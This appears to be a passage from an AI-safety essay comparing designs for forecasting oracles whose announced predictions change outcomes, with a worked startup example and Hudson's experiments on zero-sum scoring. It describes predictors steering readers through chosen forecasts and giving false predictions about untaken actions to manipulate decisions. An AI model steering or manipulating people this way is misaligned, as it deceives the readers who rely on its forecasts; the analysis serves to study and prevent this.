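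Researchers should also train many copies of the oracle from different starting weights. If nearly all the copies follow the same rule, something about the architecture or the data favours it. If their answers vary widely, knowing what one oracle does would be little help in predicting another, even if both had perfect training records.

The experimenters could start some copies from a model that has already learned to pursue rewards over long tasks, and see whether those copies become score maximizers more often than the others. To check for steering, they could replace the banks with the two payment apps and run the swap test.

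## Can the choice of fixed point be taken away from the model?

An experiment could show how a particular model picks among self-confirming answers, but designers can also try to take the choice away from the model. There are several proposals for doing this, and they differ in what the founder would hear, what happens to her afterwards, and who makes the choice instead.

### Keep the erased-world answer

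The simplest design stops the model from recognizing episodes in which its answer will be read. The founder then receives the answer 0.40, but her chance falls to 0.31 once her investors read it.

Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world the reader isn't in. How much this matters depends on what the reader does with the number. Suppose she would take a job elsewhere if her chance of success were below 0.35. She reads 0.40 and stays, although her chance is 0.31 now that she has read the answer. A label such as "0.40 if nobody had read this" would be accurate, but she would still have to work out how reading it changed her chance.

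Holtman's defence of the erased-world answer as a warning, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, holds even when no announced forecast could come true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harbour crane will collapse this month with probability 0.3, and that any forecast above 0.1 leads to an inspection, which cuts the risk to 0.01. No announcement is correct, since a forecast of 0.1 or less leaves the risk at 0.3 and a higher one reduces it to 0.01. An oracle limited to answers that stay true once announced would have nothing to report. The erased-world answer, 0.3, would lead to the inspection and get the crane repaired.

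This defence works for the crane because people who read the forecast act to prevent what it predicts. The founder's investors follow the forecast instead, so a pessimistic one makes her prospects worse. The erased-world answer is therefore a good warning when people respond by preventing the event, but not when they respond by giving up.

Holtman's own version plans with a model of the world where people always see a blank screen, but it has no real blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would. This would provide plenty of data without withholding any answers. But companies nobody asked about may differ from companies whose founders were worried enough to ask, a problem that random erasure avoids.

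### Put a simpler oracle inside the prediction

The simple oracle with fixed probabilities that Rubi and Johannes suggest as a replacement also leaves the model only one answer. If it always announces s, the real oracle announces f(s), which is a single number for any s.

With s = 0.5 the founder hears 0.42, but her chance after hearing this is 0.32. Rubi and Johannes say such an oracle makes imperfect predictions about the real world. They consider the approach relatively safe but leave open which simple oracle to use. They warn against letting the real oracle influence that choice, though they think people could easily specify a particular replacement.

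On the founder's curve, f(s) takes every value from 0.05 to 0.95 as s goes from 0 to 1, so a designer could get almost any answer by choosing s. Requiring accuracy narrows the options. Announcing f(s) makes the founder's chance f(f(s)), which differs from f(s) by at most the steepest slope of f times the distance from s to f(s). To be sure of an accurate forecast, the designer needs an s close to f(s), which means an s close to a fixed point. The designer then has to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, which is the choice the simple oracle was supposed to remove.

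Operators can choose one value of s, the erased-world answer, without taking a view about outcomes. Suppose they publish the answers of an erasure-trained oracle and train a second model to predict what happens afterwards, keeping the second model's answers secret. The second model learns to predict 0.31 for companies like the founder's, because it trains on real outcomes after people have read 0.40. Publishing 0.31 in place of 0.40 would lower her chance again, to 0.23. But the operators could use the second model's answers privately to see how much their forecasts harm the people who ask for them, and stop answering the kinds of question where the harm is large.

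### Let separate code choose

In the two-part design of Bengio and colleagues, the predictor answers hypothetical questions and separate code decides what to publish. For a question y in context x, the code looks for values of q that satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability and "do" means that somebody sets the announcement to q by hand. This is the condition f(p) = p again, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction. If no value satisfies it, the code can publish the one that comes closest.

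The predictor never has to choose a fixed point. Given what it knows, the question "How likely is success if she reads 0.9?" has one answer, and so does the same question about 0.1. There are several candidates only when deciding what to publish.

Suppose the code tries every announcement from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Estimates are never exact, so it accepts any announcement within 0.005 of the predicted chance. On the founder's curve it accepts 0.10 and all fourteen values from 0.78 to 0.91, so somebody has to write a rule for choosing among them.

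The auditable criteria that Bengio and colleagues allow include the predictor's training loss, its calibration on past data, how closely a candidate meets the consistency condition, and the predicted probability of harm. Only the predicted probability of harm gives the code a sound basis for choosing 0.9 over 0.1. Training loss and calibration describe the predictor, so they are the same for every candidate. All the true fixed points meet the consistency condition perfectly, so small estimation errors would determine any ranking by how closely they meet it.

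If the harm is the failure of her company, the code outputs 0.91, the highest value it accepts, and she succeeds with probability 0.91. If the harm is a bank run, the same rule gives 0.10 on the bank-run curve, which keeps depositors calm. The exponential scoring rules couldn't produce both results.

The code's tolerance for error matters because a rule that minimizes harm will use all of it. With a tolerance of 0.01, the founder would hear 0.93.

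The code still steers the outcome, but it follows a rule that people wrote and can read, test and replace. Unlike a score maximizer, the rule is also limited to forecasts that roughly come true. This is better than a preference hidden in a network's weights, but it still involves a value judgment. Rubi and Johannes point out that asking an oracle to pick the fixed point that is better for humanity raises the same alignment question as an AI that acts on the world directly, and that avoiding this question was a reason to build oracles.

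Bengio and colleagues accept that people must define the harm, and say that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that the definition can be imperfect because it affects only the deployed safeguards, not the predictor's training. This is convincing for a bank run, which almost nobody wants, but less helpful for the two payment apps, where one owner's success is the other's failure. Rubi and Johannes mention prediction markets on whether a named person will find a romantic partner. A high price makes the person look desirable, and a low one suggests a hidden flaw. Code that always announced the higher number would help the people it described, but might harm the readers who were deciding whom to meet.

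Publishing the rule could also change the reaction function. Investors who learn that the code favors good news may trust its forecasts less, and on the founder's curve even slight doubt removes the optimistic fixed points. A record of forecasts that came true might restore that trust.

The guardrail raises a similar problem. It compares the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), after publishing an answer with the log-odds after publishing nothing. If the founder hears nothing, her company fails with probability 0.6. Announcing a 0.40 chance of success raises the log-odds of failure by about 0.40, and announcing 0.10 raises them by about 1.79. A threshold of 0.3 would block both answers but allow 0.91. Founders would soon learn that the oracle publishes only encouraging answers, and they would treat silence as bad news. Bengio and colleagues warn that their analysis assumes withholding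 an answer is the cautious option, and here it might not be.

These difficulties grow with the length of the answer. If the oracle gives a probability in hundredths, the code has at most 101 candidates to check. If it writes reports, the code might have to search through millions of texts for one that comes true and has the best predicted consequences, which amounts to planning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a complete system can be an agent even if its predictor isn't.

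### Report a range

Heitzig wants to remove the choice without giving it to anyone else. A rule fixed in advance determines which set of probabilities his oracle publishes. Let f(C) be the chance of the event if people read the set C. When C contains one number, f is the ordinary reaction function. When C is empty, the oracle gives no information, and f(C) is the erased-world answer, a.

Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from announcing some part of it, including the whole set and nothing at all. In symbols, C = F(C), where

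F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The chance after people read C is then always one of the values in C.

Such a set always exists, even where no single answer is correct. A larger set has all the parts of a smaller one, so F(C) never shrinks as C grows. Tarski's theorem requires only this, so the reaction function itself may jump, fall or rise. The theorem also guarantees a smallest self-consistent set, contained in all the others, which the oracle reports. The construction leaves no room for preference because each member of the set makes the next one necessary. The value a must be in the set because people might learn nothing, the reaction to a must be in it because a is, and so on.

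The government that rescues companies with an announced chance of failure above 0.5 is a good test because no single number was correct in that case. A company fails with probability 0.8 without a rescue and 0.1 with one. Suppose that there is no rescue without a forecast, and that the government acts on the highest number it reads. The set starts with 0.8. Announcing 0.8 leads to a rescue, which adds 0.1 to the set. Announcing 0.1 leads to no rescue, which gives 0.8 again. Announcing both numbers leads to a rescue and a 0.1 chance of failure, which is already in the set, so the smallest self-consistent set is {0.1, 0.8}. If readers don't affect the event at all, the set contains only a, so the founder of a company with indifferent investors would hear an ordinary forecast.

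For the founder's own question, Heitzig has to specify how people react to a range. In his model they respond to its midpoint m, but a wide range unsettles them and pulls her chance towards 0.4. If the range has width w,

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · f(m) + 0.6w · 0.4.

The smallest set is then awkward to publish, because it consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus separate points scattered thinly up to 0.40. Heitzig therefore restricts the oracle to intervals.

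His main theorem about intervals has two conditions. The reaction to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as the number rises. And announcing a range must never produce a chance outside the span of chances that its individual values would produce. The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the erased-world answer to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. For the founder, the calculation starts at 0.40 and extends the interval downwards to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and so on, until it reaches

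[0.10, 0.40].

Heitzig's unsettled investors break the second condition for some narrow ranges, but the interval calculation gives the same result for them. Below 0.4, a wider range only raises her chance towards 0.4, so it can't extend the interval in either direction.

The answer also passes the rewording test. If she asks about failure, the oracle reports 0.60 to 0.90, which is the same information. The rule doesn't depend on which outcome anybody wants, so it isn't steering. But the answer still affects her chance of success. With Heitzig's investors, that chance is about 0.22 after they read "0.10 to 0.40", compared with 0.31 after they read a plain 0.40. The pessimistic end of the range comes from imagining that she keeps asking and correcting, although she may ask only once.

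Heitzig acknowledges that the smallest set ends up in whichever basin contains the erased-world answer, so the founder never learns that 0.8 and 0.9 would also come true. He offers an even-handed variant: the smallest self-consistent set that contains the erased-world answer and every self-confirming single answer. For her this is [0.10, 0.90]. Her chance after reading it is about 0.41, almost what it would have been without a forecast, since she learns little from so wide a range. Heitzig calls the choice between the two variants a real modelling decision. People make it once, before anyone asks a question, and it applies to every question. That leaves much less room for favouritism than choosing case by case, though on this curve the decision still changes the founder's chance by 19 percentage points.

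The smallest interval also changes abruptly at the border between the basins. A founder whose erased-world answer is 0.79 hears "0.10 to 0.79", and one at 0.81 hears "0.81 to 0.90". Heitzig accepts this because repeated correction leads in opposite directions from the two sides of 0.8. He rejects the milder-looking rule of stopping at the nearest stable fixed point. For a founder with an erased-world answer of 0.6, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, that rule would report 0.6 to 0.9, but announcing just 0.6 produces 0.54, which is outside the range.

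Forecasts of several quantities at once need shapes with more dimensions than an interval. Heitzig shows that a finite family of shapes with flat faces is enough, so the calculation always ends. But for d quantities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an accuracy of ε requires a setting k of at least 3d/ε and (2k + 1)^d − 1 directions for the faces. Five quantities at an accuracy of 0.05 need about 78 trillion directions. Real cases may need far fewer, but the proof doesn't show this.

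The construction could fit into the two-part design of Bengio and colleagues. A network would predict the chance of success if each hypothetical interval were published, and a fixed search would use those predictions to choose the interval to publish. Trainers could grade the network with an ordinary proper scoring rule because it still predicts single probabilities. Heitzig adds that gradients must not flow back through the search, since the network could otherwise learn to influence where the search ends.

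### Predict each decision separately

A forecast affects events through what its readers do. The oracle could therefore give the founder's investors one probability for each decision open to them, for example 0.8 if they put in two million dollars and 0.1 if they put in nothing. If the forecast affects the outcome only through their decision, these probabilities stay correct whatever the investors read. The investors then choose between a hopeful future and a gloomy one by making an ordinary investment decision.

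But a predictor may now give a false prediction about one decision to bring about another. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson describes a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient dies with probability 0.9 without the extra care and 0.2 with it. If the predictor gives a single number, 0.7 has the best expected Brier score. The patient then gets no extra care and dies with probability 0.9, for an expected penalty of 0.13. Any higher number gets the patient extra care, but the expected penalty is above 0.4.

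Asking for two numbers doesn't solve this. If the predictor honestly reports a risk of 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it, the doctors give the care and the expected penalty is 0.16. If it instead claims that the risk with extra care is 0.95, the doctors withhold the care, so nobody tests the false claim, and the accurate forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of only 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the reader always takes the action that looks best.

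Hudson avoids the impossibility by using at least two predictors and scoring each relative to the others. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. An easily predicted outcome helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the doctors towards one. For each treatment, the doctors use whichever prediction is more favourable. Suppose both predictors give a risk of 0.95 with extra care. If either switches to the true figure, 0.2, the doctors give the care. The predictor that switched then has an expected penalty of 0.16 and the other about 0.72, so it comes out 0.56 ahead. Likewise, if one predictor exaggerates the benefits of a useless treatment, the other scores better by giving the true risk.

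Hudson proves that in every Nash equilibrium the reader takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and the predictions about that action are honest. The scoring rule doesn't need to include the reader's values. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition works whatever consistent preferences the reader has, so engineers are unlikely to get this result by accident.

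Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated reader with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately let the models improve their scores during training by influencing the reader's choice. Models trained without zero-sum scoring became the most accurate about the actions the reader took, because they pushed the reader towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the reader's results levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the reader's results kept rising.

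In a second experiment, the models had already learned to manipulate the reader. Training one against an exact copy of itself reduced the manipulation about as well as removing the incentive. Hudson also used dropout to produce two slightly different predictions from the same model, and competition between them reduced the manipulation faster and further. These results show that the incentive has the effect the theorem predicts when training acts on it directly. An erasure-trained oracle would never have been trained under that incentive, so its behaviour would still depend on how it generalized.

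The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, whereas real forecasters disagree. The predictors also have little incentive to be accurate about actions nobody takes. Hudson shows that readers can strengthen this incentive by choosing at random among the actions they find acceptable, without risking a terrible one.

The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a prediction about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. The predictor could still influence the order, perhaps by forecasting a disappointing meal so that the diner picks something cheap. Long lists are manageable, because repeatedly splitting a list of a million actions in half takes only about 20 comparisons. The founder's forecast also affects how hard everyone works, which "the investors put in two million dollars" doesn't specify. A bank run is harder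 still, because thousands of depositors decide separately and no single decision-maker can compare the options.

### Where the estimates come from

Most of these designs require data on how readers would react, which erased episodes can't provide because nobody reads the answers in them. The table compares what each design requires when applied to the founder's curve. The outcomes for the two intervals assume investors who behave as Heitzig's do.

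| Design | What the founder hears | Her chance afterwards | Reactions the designers must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased-world answer | 0.40 | 0.31 | None |
| Simple oracle that always says 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.32 | To 0.5 only |
| Code that picks the least harmful answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | To every candidate |
| Smallest interval | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 | To numbers from 0.40 down to 0.10 |
| Even-handed interval | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 | To every single number |

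Estimation errors affect these designs differently. Suppose the predictor underestimates her chance by one percentage point after every announcement. The code that minimizes harm then finds no acceptable answer near the top and returns 0.09 instead of 0.91. The even-handed interval shrinks to 0.08–0.40. The smallest interval hardly changes, with its lower end moving from 0.10 to 0.08, and the erased-world answer doesn't change at all. The designs that could give her the best news depend most on numbers that are never checked in erased training.

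Predictions for separate decisions are a partial exception. In an erased episode the investors still decide something, so the operators can score the hidden forecast for that decision. But investors have their own reasons for their decisions. Suppose half of all startups are strong and half are weak, and investors can tell them apart but the oracle can't. With funding, a strong startup succeeds with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.2. Without a forecast to read, investors fund only the strong ones, so the oracle learns to say "0.8 if funded". If investors then believe this forecast and fund every startup, only half succeed. Zero-sum scoring doesn't correct the error, because both predictors learn the same 0.8 from the same episodes.

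Records of published answers can fill in only part of the reaction function. Code that always tells such founders 0.91 would look well calibrated in an audit, but its record wouldn't show how they react to being told 0.10. An oracle that publishes only intervals never observes the reactions to single numbers that Heitzig's theorem uses to build the interval.

Training the reaction estimates on published answers would also bring back the incentive that erasure removed. The founder never sees those estimates, but the code uses them to decide what she reads. With a Brier score, a model whose estimates led the code to announce 0.8 would have an expected penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for a model whose estimates led the code to announce 0.9. Selecting models by score would favour the second even if both were equally honest.

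The operators could deal with this by randomizing again. In a small random share of episodes, they would publish a number from a source that ignores the new model's estimates, and they would train the model only on the outcomes of those episodes. Its estimates would then have no influence on the outcomes used to score them, just as a hidden answer has none. But the published numbers would have to vary widely to reveal the whole curve, which would mislead some founders.
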